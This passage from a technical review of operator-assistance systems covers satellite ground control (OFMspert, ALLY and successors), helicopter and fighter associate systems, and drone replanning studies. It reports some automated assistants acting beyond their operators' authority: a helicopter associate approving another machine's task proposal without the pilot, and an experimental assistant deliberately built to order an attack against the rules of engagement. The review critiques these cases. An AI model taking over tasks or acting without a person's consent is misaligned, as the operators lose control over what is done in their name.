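1. The scheduler connects PM. OFMspert posts the tasks of checking PM's data in its control room, checking the data at the ends of the equipment chain, and checking the hardware. When GEO connects, OFMspert posts the same tasks for GEO.
2. The operator opens the main telemetry page. OFMspert links this to the control-room check for both satellites.
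3. A recorder that serves PM fails. OFMspert posts a plan to replace it, with four tasks: find a recorder that is free now, find out how long PM will need it, find one that no other satellite has booked, and give the replacement command.
4. The operator opens the main telemetry page again. OFMspert now links the request to three tasks, because the page also helps to establish how long PM will need a recorder.
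5. The operator opens the schedule of another recorder. OFMspert links this to the search for an unbooked one.
6. The operator opens the schedule of a communication line. No line has failed, so OFMspert finds no task for this action and leaves it unlinked.

OFMspert therefore interprets the same request for the telemetry page more broadly after the failure than before it. The designers wanted to give the operator the benefit of the doubt, but this means OFMspert can credit the operator with a check that never took place. For example, an operator who opens the page in step 4 only to see how long PM has left may not look at GEO's data, but OFMspert would still count GEO as checked because it could not follow the operator's gaze.

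In the 1988 version, which the worked example uses, OFMspert drew links only when an action arrived. But Mitchell's 1990 report says that OFMspert keeps a list of unexplained actions and rechecks it after processing new events, in case one of them explains an earlier action. The request in step 6 would go on this list. If the communication line then failed, OFMspert might infer that the operator had been looking for a spare.

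OFMspert also keeps a task until an event ends the function the task belongs to. Before removing the task, it counts the actions that supported it and records their times. If it deleted information sooner, it might report that the operator had skipped a step that the operator had taken.

### Comparing the inferences with human readings

The team tested OFMspert's inferences about operators' actions before giving it any control, because an assistant that misreads the operator will offer the wrong help. In one study, an expert on the control centre went through the logs of ten operators, three sessions each, and judged the purpose of every action. In the other, two operators explained their actions aloud over seven sessions, and an experimenter asked "Why?" whenever they forgot. The team then compared OFMspert's interpretation of each action with the one given by the expert or operator.

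The 1989 report assigns the results to the two studies as in the table below, while the 1990 report and the short paper *OFMspert* reverse them. The raw counts in the 1989 report confirm the table's version. For the two operators who spoke aloud, OFMspert matched 30 of 42 (71.4%) and 40 of 58 (69.0%) requests for the main telemetry page. The average is 70.2%, the figure in the right-hand column.

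| Operator's action | Match with the expert (%) | Match with the operators' own reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Build a chain for a satellite | 100 | 100 |
| Dismantle a chain | 97.1 | 100 |
| Answer a request for a contact | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| Repair a chain after a scheduling failure | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Replace failed equipment | 75.3 | 94.8 |
| Open the page for the ends of the chain | 100 | 76.5 |
| Open the main telemetry page | 96.3 | 70.2 |
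| Open the page for the middle of the chain | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| Open a satellite's schedule | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| Open the control centre's schedule | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| Open an equipment schedule | 21.8 | 90.3 |
| Open the events page | 17.7 | 53.9 |
| Open the page of pending requests | 16.7 | 33.3 |

OFMspert interpreted the command to build a chain correctly every time in both studies, and it did well with most other commands. It did much worse with requests for some displays, matching the expert on only about a fifth of those for equipment schedules and even fewer of those for the events and pending pages. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to OFMspert's lack of a model of planning and browsing.

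That explanation fits the expert's results, but it doesn't explain why the match for equipment schedules rises from 21.8% to 90.3% when the operators give their own reasons. The expert read the logs afterwards and may have taken many of these requests as looking ahead. Operators who must justify every click may also browse less, or give a more definite reason than they had. With only two operators, personal habit could also account for much of the gap. Some of the percentages rest on very few cases. The 33.3% for the pending page comes from nine requests, of which OFMspert matched four of six for one operator and none of three for the other.

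An operator's commands usually show what the operator intends more clearly than the displays the operator opens, but by the time a command is given, the assistant has little left to anticipate. The operator opens displays earlier, while still deciding, so they would be more useful evidence for an assistant meant to help in time. At the bridge, an operator who orders drone 2 home has made the intention plain, while one who opens the battery panel may be thinking of sending drone 2 home or giving it another pier, or may have no particular action in mind.

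### ALLY's controls

Before adding controls to OFMspert, the team watched two experienced operators run the simulation together. One was in charge, and the other assisted without always waiting for orders. The assistant looked for faults, reminded the other operator of unfinished work, and took over whole functions or small parts of them. Together they did better than a single operator. The team designed ALLY to behave much like the human assistant.

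ALLY had its own screen and mouse next to the operator's three monitors, so it did not rearrange the displays that the operator already used. The screen showed the time, a set of buttons and a running list of messages. Most of the buttons corresponded to functions in the operator function model, and each opened a menu on which the operator chose how much of the work to hand over. For a request for an unscheduled contact, the menu had seven entries:

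| Menu entry | What ALLY did | What the operator still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Show question | Repeated the request | Everything |
| Show equipment needed | Listed the equipment the satellite required | Check capacity, find machines, answer, build the chain |
| Check mission schedules | Checked the centre's capacity and the satellite's other bookings | Find machines, answer, build the chain |
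| Check equipment schedules | Looked for free machines of each kind | Check capacity, answer, build the chain |
| Determine answer | Made both checks and reported the result | Send the answer, build the chain |
| Answer question | Made both checks and sent the answer | Build the chain |
| Configure mission | Made both checks, sent the answer and built the chain | Nothing |

ALLY did only what the chosen entry specified. If the operator selected "Answer question" and the answer was yes, ALLY sent the answer and then offered to build the chain, because the operator function model showed that the function was incomplete. If the operator asked it to find a replacement for a failed processor, ALLY named a free one and offered to install it. The operator could accept, decline or do the job by hand. This arrangement avoids a common problem in delegation, in which the two parties have different ideas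 of where the task ends.

The operator could abandon a request by clicking outside the menu, and could stop a task under way with a button marked "Interrupt". When interrupted, ALLY dropped the task without reporting what it had found. That kept the rule simple, but an operator who interrupted a long search for spare equipment lost the partial results.

Without being asked, ALLY continually checked the data at the ends of every active chain, and if something looked wrong, it traced the fault and named the suspected component. It replaced the component only if the operator told it to. In the four-stage scheme, ALLY gathered and analysed information by itself, while action remained under management by consent. This gave ALLY the part of the job that people found hardest, since a computer can watch five chains at once and a person tends to take them in turn.

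If the operator had not responded after a while to a system request to build, repair or dismantle a chain, ALLY also gave a reminder and offered to do the task. It did not repeat the reminder if the operator declined, because the designers reasoned that the operator might have a good reason to wait and that repeated reminders would be annoying. This rule suits a centre where the worst result is an idle recorder or some lost data. It is less suitable for a low battery at the bridge, where an operator who dismisses the message with two minutes left may need another when 30 seconds remain.

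ALLY fits more than one role in Schulte, Donath and Lange's notation. Mitchell describes it as the operator's subordinate, and it acts as a tool when it finds a spare processor on request. But it acts as a worker when it looks for faults and reminds the operator of unfinished work. An assistant that takes tasks on request may need both roles, because its offer to finish a function is of little use unless it at least partly understands the function's purpose.

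### What ALLY got wrong

ALLY sometimes raised false alarms about software faults and sometimes missed real ones, because the data varied randomly even when the equipment was working properly. The operator could remove a suspected component from ALLY's list of failures or add one that ALLY had missed.

Its other weakness was planning. To decide whether the centre could accept an unscheduled contact, ALLY estimated when the contact would start and checked whether all the necessary equipment was free from then until the end. It could not shift the start, so if one processor was due to become free 30 seconds later, ALLY answered no, where a person would have noticed that a short wait solved the problem. At other times ALLY answered yes, but the operator took longer than it had allowed for, and by then another satellite had a claim on the equipment. As with a veto window, the calculation depended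 on an accurate estimate of the operator's response time.

### The experiment

Ten undergraduates in Air Force officer training each ran the simulated control centre, first with a well-trained human assistant and then with ALLY. There were 24 sessions of about 45 minutes, starting with eight of basic training. Next came three training sessions and four scored sessions with the human assistant, then five training sessions and four scored sessions with ALLY. The team compared the two arrangements on 16 measures, including the time to deal with each kind of fault and the number of correct answers to requests.

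Only two of the 16 measures differed significantly, and both favoured ALLY. Cadets with ALLY dealt more quickly with software faults that stopped the data altogether, and they gave more correct answers to requests for unscheduled contacts. In questionnaires, the cadets found ALLY more efficient and the human assistant more natural. They also wanted better ways to talk with ALLY and to clear up misunderstandings, according to the paper *OFMspert*.

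The result about software faults makes sense because ALLY watched every chain all the time. Some cadets developed ways of working with ALLY that caught these faults sooner than either could have alone.

The result about requests is odder, since this was the task on which ALLY was known to make mistakes. Mitchell's explanation is that the cadets also knew this, so they regularly checked ALLY's answers and caught errors. ALLY alone handled these requests about as well as the human assistant did, so the advantage came from the cadets' checking.

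The outcome was different for scheduling conflicts, which ALLY could not foresee and could respond to only once they occurred. Cadets who left these conflicts to ALLY stopped planning ahead, while those who did best with ALLY kept watching the schedule themselves. The same weakness in planning thus led to more care in one task and some neglect in the other. One likely reason is that a cadet can see and remember a wrong answer to a request. When ALLY fails to anticipate a conflict, it gives no wrong answer for the cadet to check, and the problem comes to light later than it should.

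This does not justify making an assistant less reliable to keep its operator alert, because the checking worked under favourable conditions. The cadets had learned in training where ALLY went wrong, and they had access to the schedules it used and time to read them. An operator without these advantages may simply accept the answer, which is a form of automation bias. On the bridge, it would be better to tell the operator exactly which judgements the assistant makes badly, such as flight times in gusty wind, and to make the data for checking them easy to reach.

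### How far the statistics go

The team counted a difference as significant at the 0.10 level. At that level, a test of two equal arrangements will show a significant difference one time in ten. Sixteen such tests would yield 16 × 0.10 = 1.6 significant differences by chance on average, so the two that the team found are roughly what chance alone would produce. If the tests were independent, two or more would occur by chance almost half the time. They were probably not independent, because all the measures came from the same cadets in the same sessions, but that does not change the average of 1.6.

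How ALLY worked plausibly explains both findings, which makes them more credible than two arbitrary differences. But Mitchell could also have found a plausible explanation for other results, such as faster replacement of failed equipment, so the two findings are best treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

The other 14 measures are weaker evidence of equality than they appear. A test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the sample is too small to reveal it, and ten cadets is a small sample. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example ten seconds in replacing a failed processor, and then show that the data rule out a difference that large. The lenient 0.10 level helps a little because it makes real differences easier to detect, but it does not make up for skipping this step.

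Practice may also have favoured ALLY. If every cadet followed Mitchell's listed order, scoring with the human assistant began in session 12 and scoring with ALLY in session 21, after nine more sessions on the same simulator. It is unclear whether the team balanced the order. Mitchell's analysis includes a factor called "Group", which might refer to two groups that worked with the assistants in opposite orders, but the 1990 report contains no explanation of it. The report gives a total of 240 hours of data, but 240 sessions of 45 minutes come to 180 hours. Only 80 of those sessions, or 60 hours, were for scoring.

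No cadets worked alone in the scored sessions, so the experiment did not measure how much ALLY improved on having no assistant. The pair of operators that the team had watched earlier did better than a single operator, and ALLY seemed to match a human assistant. Together, these findings suggest that ALLY is better than no assistant, but they are about different people.

Later summaries left out details. According to the abstract of *ALLY*, operators did at least as well with ALLY as with a human, "and in some cases even better", while Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, mention no significant differences. The evidence best supports a more modest conclusion than either: trained novices could work with ALLY about as effectively as with a human assistant, with no sign of a large loss.

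### The successors to ALLY

The next assistant, GT-MOCA, addressed the complaint that ALLY was hard to communicate with. It replaced ALLY's menus with a picture of the model itself, showing the activities currently expected. The operator could inspect an activity, ask for a checklist of its steps or hand it over. According to Jones's *Intelligent Resources for Satellite Ground Control Operations*, when the operator handed over an activity, the program marked that activity and everything beneath it as GT-MOCA's. It marked the activity above as "shared" as long as the operator kept some other part of it. These markings are a useful addition to an authority table, which does not show who is currently doing a task.

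NASA controllers, who were more realistic users, also worked with GT-MOCA on a detailed simulation. *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) reports that they found it useful and did better with it on certain parts of the job. Elsewhere it reports no significant difference from the standard two-person team, which raises the same doubt as before about whether the two performed equally well. Jones lists the lack of support for planning and poor connections between the various aids among GT-MOCA's limitations.

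GT-FIXIT helped controllers with faults that somebody had already solved. Experienced staff had once stayed for 25 years, but tenure had fallen to under 12 months, and the records of past faults were on paper in another room, filed by date. GT-FIXIT searched an electronic collection of these records for cases that resembled the current one. In a test with eight teams, each made up of a NASA controller and a colleague working for the experimenters, it improved all six measures of speed and accuracy in handling faults. The test compared GT-FIXIT with the existing tools, so some of the gain may have come from having the records in the room.

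Callantine and colleagues recall that OFMspert did poorly when the researchers applied it to flying a Boeing 727, an older airliner whose crew navigate by continuous adjustment instead of separate commands. OFMspert's model consists of distinct states and events, and continuous adjustment provides few of these. Later work on the more automated Boeing 757 and 767, where pilots select modes and enter settings, went reasonably well. This suggests the method would suit the bridge operator, who assigns tasks to drones, better than someone who steers a drone with a joystick.

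By the mid-1990s NASA wanted to cut the cost of running older satellites by 70%, and it turned from assisting operators to doing without them. Goddard built a program called Genie to run contacts with the SAMPEX satellite at night and at weekends with nobody present. Georgia Tech researchers watched 19 contacts in 1996, and somebody had to step in during every one. NASA was so shocked that it had them repeat the study in 1997, after the operators had gained more than a year of additional experience. The results from 18 further contacts were very similar. Over both studies, the operators chose not to use Genie at all in seven of the 37 contacts and used it only as an adviser in 11.

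The Georgia Tech alternative, AutoPass, used OFMspert's model to do the operator's job instead of interpreting it. The model included the operators' own methods of recovering from problems. For example, if the satellite had received a different number of commands than the ground had sent, AutoPass started the same checks that a controller would. Eight SAMPEX controllers watched replays of contacts run by Genie and by AutoPass, and tried to explain what had gone wrong at each irregular event. In early results, they succeeded much more often with AutoPass, and could usually suggest a software change that would prevent a repeat.

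A model of this kind is limited by its list of tasks, as the missing planning function had shown from the start. Apprentice, the last system in the series, was meant to let the operators fill the gaps themselves. It ran in the background while they worked, compared each action with the one the model predicted, and saved the cases where the two differed. Afterwards the operators could replay a case and correct the model without a programmer's help. When the grant ended in 1999, the team had not yet tested Apprentice and was planning a trial with another satellite, TRACE.

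## Letting the assistant step in on its own initiative

Without being asked, ALLY only gave warnings, reminders or offers. Some later assistants may finish a task that the operator never gave them. An intervention is any step an assistant takes unasked, from giving a hint to taking over a task. Intervening too readily interrupts the operator and takes away work that keeps the operator informed, while waiting too long lets through mistakes the assistant should catch.

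In Onken and Schulte's approach, the assistant leaves the work to the crew for as long as possible. When it has to step in, it follows two requirements that Onken set out in 1994. It first guides the crew's attention, and it reduces their workload only if they still have too much to do. Under a third rule, the assistant takes over a task as a last resort if the crew cannot in principle do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

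A planning agent from the same Munich group follows more detailed rules. It intervenes as little and as late as possible, and in small steps, because a pilot may not understand a complicated proposal. It also settles for a plan that is good enough. People under pressure usually stop planning once they have an acceptable plan, so a stream of slightly better plans would interrupt them for little benefit.

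### How the helicopter associate estimates workload

Yannick Brand and Axel Schulte built these rules into an associate system for the two-person crew of a military transport helicopter. The pilot in command plans the mission and directs three reconnaissance drones, while the pilot flying controls the helicopter and manages its equipment. The associate acts as a third crew member and helps both pilots.

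The associate relies on a task model, a hierarchy of everything the crew might have to do. For each task, the model records how long it takes, its constraints, the mental effort it requires and the ways the crew and machine can share it. For instance, setting up the helicopter's systems after take-off has three versions, from manual to automatic. The associate breaks the mission plan down into the smallest tasks in the model and arranges them on a timeline.

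The associate next infers what each pilot is doing. OFMspert had to do this from commands and display requests alone, whereas the associate also has a gaze tracker and speech recognition. The associate treats each glance, button press or spoken phrase as evidence for one or more tasks. It combines the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief unassigned when the evidence fits several explanations. A task counts as part of the pilot's current activity if the belief in it exceeds 0.5. At one recorded moment, the associate inferred that the pilot was flying and talking on the intercom, while the belief in a radio check was too low to count. Gaze tracking can't establish whether a pilot who looked at a display took in what it showed.

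The associate then estimates how hard the pilot is working. Each task in the model has eight demand values. Six are for seeing, hearing and thinking, each divided into a spatial and a verbal part, and two are for responding by hand and by voice. To combine the values of simultaneous tasks, the associate uses a table of conflicts from Wickens's multiple-resource theory, according to which tasks interfere more if they draw on the same mental resource. For example, steering while studying a map is harder than steering while listening to someone.

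The eight values show which resource is scarce, and the inferred activity shows which tasks are using it up. A single workload figure could show that a pilot was overloaded, but not what to do about it. However, the eight values depend only on the task, so they may be wrong for a pilot who is tired or unusually skilled.

The method also requires people to list the tasks beforehand. An assistant built on a language model might recognise unlisted tasks, but it would still need an estimate of how demanding they are to judge whether the operator could take on another task.

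### What triggers an intervention

Three kinds of problem lead the associate to consider stepping in. The first is a neglected task, meaning one on the timeline that the crew has not done in time. The second is a predicted overload, which the associate finds by simulating the coming minutes of the plan and looking for periods when the combined demand exceeds a threshold. The third is a critical event that the associate cannot foresee, such as a new enemy position, an equipment failure or a threat to a drone.

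Neglected tasks are the hardest to interpret, because a task that the pilot has deliberately postponed looks the same on the timeline as one the pilot has forgotten. Critical events are clearer, but an assistant that responded only to events would take no account of how busy the operator was. The associate therefore puts every trigger through the same three questions:

1. Is the crew already working on the problem? If so, the associate has no need to step in.
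2. If not, could the crew deal with it on top of everything else? If so, the associate only draws attention to it.
3. If the crew could not, is the risk high or extreme? If it is, the associate may take the task over. Otherwise it makes the task simpler.

The associate draws the pilot's attention by opening a message box on the cockpit display and highlighting the objects concerned. It can simplify a task by switching other equipment to a higher level of automation or by adding a button that carries out a proposed solution. The pilot can also trigger the solution from the control stick. When the associate takes over a task, a synthetic voice announces the task and the display adds it to a list.

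### A worked case at the bridge

Suppose the bridge operator is steering drone 1 by hand under the deck to get a difficult picture of a bearing, while talking to the highways authority on the phone. A train is running early, and drone 4 is hovering over the line. The demands in the table below are invented values from 0 to 10, and the operator can manage a total of 10 for any one resource. This example adds the demands on each resource instead of using the table of conflicts.

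| Resource | Steer drone 1 | Talk on the phone | Move drone 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, spatial | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Seeing, verbal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hearing, spatial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing, verbal | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Thinking, spatial | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Thinking, verbal | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Responding by hand | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Responding by voice | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The operator is looking at the picture from drone 1 and has not touched the controls for drone 4. The assistant's belief that the operator is moving drone 4 is 0.1, well below 0.5, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is also no, because the spatial demand on the operator's eyes would be 6 + 5 = 11. The risk is high because a train is two minutes away. If the operator has agreed beforehand that the assistant may clear the railway zone, the assistant moves drone 4 to the riverbank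 and announces the move.

The assistant would respond differently if the situation changed slightly. If the operator were only on the phone, no total would exceed 6, and the assistant would just highlight drone 4. If drone 4 were about to photograph the wrong pier instead of hovering over the railway, the risk would be low, and the assistant would offer a corrected route with a button to accept it. If the button cut the task's spatial demand from 5 to 2, the total would be 8, which the operator could manage.

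That last figure casts doubt on the takeover. If one press of a button would also have moved drone 4 off the line, the operator could have done it. Onken and Schulte's third rule allows a takeover only when the human cannot in principle do the task, and being overloaded for a moment does not meet that condition. A more restrained assistant would ask the second question again with the simplified task and take over only if the total was still too high or no time was left for an answer.

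The outcome also depends heavily on the estimates of demand, which nobody can measure directly. If steering drone 1 really has a spatial demand of 4 instead of 6, the total is 9 and the assistant should only have highlighted drone 4, not moved it.

The breakdown by resource can also guide the form of a message. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that much research on adaptive systems has focused on who does which task, but that a system can also change how much detail it presents or switch between visual and auditory output. At the bridge, a spoken warning would compete with the phone call, and a flashing symbol would compete with the camera picture. A short tone might interfere less with either.

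### Trials with helicopter pilots

Brand and Schulte tested the associate in a helicopter simulator. Their first results came from seven military pilots with an average of 3,933 flight hours. The pilots formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two. After about two days of training, they spent three days flying six missions of about 46 minutes each. The missions included many sudden threats and changes of objective to provoke mistakes, which trained pilots seldom make under normal conditions.

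In one near miss, the pilot in command was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to have another drone check the next part of the helicopter's route. The associate predicted an overload and switched the mission planner to a higher level of automation, so that it proposed tasks unprompted. The planner proposed the missing task, and because the task was urgent, the associate accepted the proposal instead of leaving that to the pilot. The pilot later rated this as very helpful. But one machine had approved another's proposal, so this was in effect a takeover. An authority table should therefore specify that only a person's approval counts as consent.

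In the other, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot flying had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the electronic warfare system. According to the gaze tracker and the controls, the pilot was flying the take-off and working out the helicopter's position on the map, two tasks that compete for the same spatial resources. The associate switched to the automatic version of the checklist. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pilot rated this intervention 6 for support, timing and suitability, and 5 for clarity.

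Sometimes the associate left the decision to the pilot. When a pilot switched on the landing lights by mistake in an area that might have been under threat, the associate pointed out the error and offered to correct it, and the pilot accepted by pressing a button on the stick.

For a later analysis, Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84% of them, found 87% useful and considered the type of intervention appropriate in 93%, but clearly understood the type in only 78%. They had enough time to solve the problem in 67% of cases, so intervening "as late as possible" may have left them too little time to act in about a third. The associate did too much in 11% of cases and too little in 14%.

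The crews did not fly comparable missions without the associate. Few suitable pilots were available and the missions were too complicated to repeat exactly, so Brand and Schulte chose an exploratory study. It shows that the whole chain, from gaze tracking to takeover, can work in real time with experienced pilots, and that they mostly welcome it. It also provides good evidence about some individual rescues. In one, the associate extended the landing gear just before touchdown, which almost certainly made a difference.

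The study cannot establish how many errors the associate prevented overall. Some crews might have noticed their mistake a few seconds later, and crews that expect to be rescued might check less carefully. The ratings cover only interventions that took place, so they leave out occasions when the associate should have stepped in but did not. Because the missions were built to cause errors, the number of rescues does not show how many to expect on ordinary flights.

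In the trials, a pilot and the associate occasionally started the same task at the same moment, and the pilot then had to work out what had happened. The designers could not rule this out completely, because both need time to turn a decision into an action. They suggested that the associate announce its next steps. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) reports a related experiment in which making such an agent's behaviour more transparent improved situation awareness, the human's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The added transparency also made the agent seem more intelligent, which may be a drawback if people then trust it more than they should.

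### Hints, simplification and takeover compared

In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System* (2020), Felix Heilemann and Axel Schulte compared the three stages in a fighter simulator. Eight active German Air Force pilots each commanded a team of combat drones from a single-seat cockpit. Enemy missile sites appeared without warning and threatened the planned route, a target, a drone or the pilot's own aircraft. The assistant gave only hints in one mission, offered a ready-made solution in another and acted by itself in the third.

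Hints did poorly because the pilots had usually noticed the threat already. They had to dismiss the message as well as deal with the missile site, and their workload rose when a drone or their own aircraft was in danger. They liked the ready-made solutions much better. When their own aircraft was under threat, they tended to prefer a takeover, though the difference was not statistically significant. In that situation they took evasive action before turning to the drones, so an assistant that dealt with the missile site in the meantime saved them time. They objected to takeovers in less critical situations.

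Solutions and takeovers had little or no effect on workload, although they were expected to reduce it. The measurement was also indirect, because pilots rated their workload with and without assistance while watching replays of missions that all included some assistance. The unassisted rating therefore seems to have been their estimate of what the workload would have been.

The assistant was designed to make a mistake in one of the four situations. The rules of engagement required the pilots to fly around a site that threatened only the route, but the assistant proposed attacking it or ordered the attack itself. The pilots rated these wrong takeovers more favourably than Heilemann and Schulte thought they deserved, possibly because a single button reversed them. Favourable ratings are therefore weak evidence that a takeover was right. The button helps only if the pilot notices the mistake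 before the drone launches the missile.

Results from the planning agent in the helicopter simulator suggest that the right amount of help depends on the phase of the mission. During planning on the ground, the agent normally made no suggestions. In the six cases where it made some, the pilots ignored or rejected them. When a threat appeared on the route in flight, the pilots accepted 13 of 18 proposals. When the whole mission's objective changed, the agent proposed a new route and new drone tasks, and the pilots accepted in 90% of cases. But they found several proposals hard to understand, especially when the proposed action was outside the displayed part of the map.

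### Faster decisions and poorer awareness

An assistant that proposes a complete solution may leave the operator knowing less about what the drones are doing. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, examined this with ten military helicopter pilots, who each directed three drones that ground units could ask to borrow. The pilots fitted these requests into the mission plan either by hand, by choosing among several workable solutions from a planning agent, or by accepting or changing the agent's single best solution.

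Each pilot flew six short missions, two in each condition. At an unannounced moment, the simulation froze and the pilot marked the drones' positions on an empty map, drawing larger areas around the positions they were less sure of.

| Measure | By hand | Choice of solutions | Single proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time (seconds) | 25.15 | 17.93 | 16.67 |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
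| Error in drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

With a single proposal, the pilots responded about eight seconds faster than by hand, but their position errors were 25% larger. They were also less certain of the positions, so they seem to have realised they had lost track. Roth and Schulte suspect that people remember a plan better if they have worked through the reasons for it.

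The middle condition, a choice of solutions, saved 7.2 of the 8.5 seconds without any loss of awareness, although it raised workload because the pilots kept switching between solutions to compare them. For the bridge operator, two or three possible routes for a drone might therefore be better than one when there is time to compare them, but a single route would make more sense when a train is approaching.

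These are trends in a small sample. Roth and Schulte state that their results are not significant, yet they later call some of the differences significant. The layout of the controls may also partly explain the faster responses, because pilots working by hand had to use buttons that were far apart, while the agent's solutions appeared in one box. The experiment also measured how fast pilots answered requests, which does not show that their plans were better.

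### How often to ask for attention

Even a useful proposal takes time to evaluate. Suppose the bridge operator needs 15 seconds to review a new plan, and other work takes up 30% of the operator's time. A new plan every 120 seconds adds 15/120 = 12.5%, for a total of 42.5%. One every 45 seconds brings the total to about 63%, and one every 30 seconds brings it to 80%. Earlier research on operators directing several vehicles found that performance can drop sharply once they are busy more than 70% of the time, so a new plan every 30 seconds would be too frequent.

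Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested different replanning intervals with people supervising a network of simulated drones and boats. Frequent replanning could cause a high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

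*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which one person supervised four vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by bidding for them. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, could add places to search and had to approve any attack. In three ten-minute sessions, a flashing button and a sound announced a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could produce one about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held back the extra plans.

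Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed plans when prompted, and those nine still changed about 30% of the plans. The researchers compared them with a perfectly obedient operator, a single person who accepted every plan immediately and never added a search. The nine found over 20% more targets than this operator at every interval, and up to 50% more at best. They also searched up to 30% more area at the two shorter intervals, but the difference disappeared at 120 seconds. They made no difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed, and the planner tracked targets well without human help.

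The results are good evidence that a person who cooperates with a planner, but does not always obey it, can improve a search. However, the researchers analysed only the nine operators who followed the prompts, who were also the best performers, so the results do not show what an average operator would add. The nine were busy 44% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the intervals, but an interval that suits them may overload others.

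The assistant can prompt the operator less often by asking only when a new plan is much better than the current one. In this system, the button was meant to flash when the predicted improvement reached 10%. But the prediction comes from a fixed formula, and Cummings and her co-authors warn that such a formula can leave out things that matter in a changing situation. At the bridge, a planner that counted only photographs per minute might keep interrupting the operator with faster routes that put off pier 3, the engineers' main concern, until nearly dark.

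The operator can also set the interval. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), most operators changed it when they had the chance. Clare and colleagues note that about 35% of participants in the earlier experiment had reported frustration in surveys, which was a reason to offer the choice.

Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. They also reported that operators favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with, whereas the 2012 paper found that the starting interval significantly influenced the choice. If the later finding is right, designers who let operators choose the interval still influence that choice through the default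 setting.

### Who should choose the level of help?

An assistant that adjusts its help to the operator's workload is hard to predict. In the worked case, it would highlight drone 4 or move it depending on an estimate the operator cannot see. The helicopter pilots mostly found their associate's behaviour understandable but rated its predictability lower. They thought more training might help, though they expected any system that adapts to workload to remain hard to predict. Heilemann and Schulte kept the assistant at one level for each mission partly to avoid such surprises.

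The alternative is adaptable automation, in which the human chooses the level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot whose level the operator can adjust at any time. Calhoun (2022) favors this approach in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. A European research project similarly aimed to let airline crews adjust the automation to suit flight conditions, according to CORDIS's *New cockpit concept targets human-machine cooperation*. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (2018) proposes putting the two pilots and the automation jointly in charge, and rejects changes of control that the system makes by itself. This arrangement still needs a rule for what happens when the pilots and the automation disagree.

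*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) provides some evidence for letting the human choose. In a fighter simulator, German Air Force pilots could give a task to a single drone or to a whole team. Delegating to the team was faster and left less room for error, but in some situations the pilots needed to direct individual drones. Because they could switch, they were able to suit the method to the situation. However, the pilots were choosing how to give orders, and a pilot who does that well may not be as good at deciding when to accept help they didn't ask for.

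Giving operators a choice may not always improve results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it revealed more about its workings, but letting them choose how much it revealed was no better than a fixed setting. A more basic problem is that choosing a level of help is itself a task. The helicopter pilots accepted the most extensive help when the mission's objective changed in flight, which is when they had the least time to look for a setting. A badly overloaded operator may not even realise they need help.

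None of these experiments compared, on the same missions and with the same pilots, an assistant that sets its own level with one whose level the operator sets. On the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Mixed-Initiative Missionmanagement* page, the Munich group lists the type, timing, frequency and scope of assistance as topics for experiments.

The operator can combine the two approaches by setting an upper limit beforehand, as in a working agreement, and letting the assistant adapt below it. The bridge operator might allow takeovers only to clear the railway zone and limit all other help to highlights and ready-made routes. During the rest of the inspection, a wrong workload estimate could then cause an unnecessary message or an unwanted button, but it could not move a drone.

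## Arranging the shared displays and controls

Designers must decide where the assistant's help appears, as well as how much it may help. A proposed route for drone 4 could appear in its own window, as a line on the operator's map, or as a finished order with a "Send" button. This choice affects how soon the operator notices the route and how easily the operator can accept it without checking. When the operator and the assistant share an interface, either can also change what a drone is doing while the other is relying on outdated information.

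### A window, an overlay or a ready-made order

A separate window for the assistant leaves the main display unchanged, as ALLY's own screen did. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes such a window in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. All the operators had production graphics, an alarm list and written procedures. One group also had a suggestion box, which gave a short version of the procedure and, before the alarm, the root cause of a predicted failure. Operators who agreed with a suggestion had to acknowledge it and then follow the steps.

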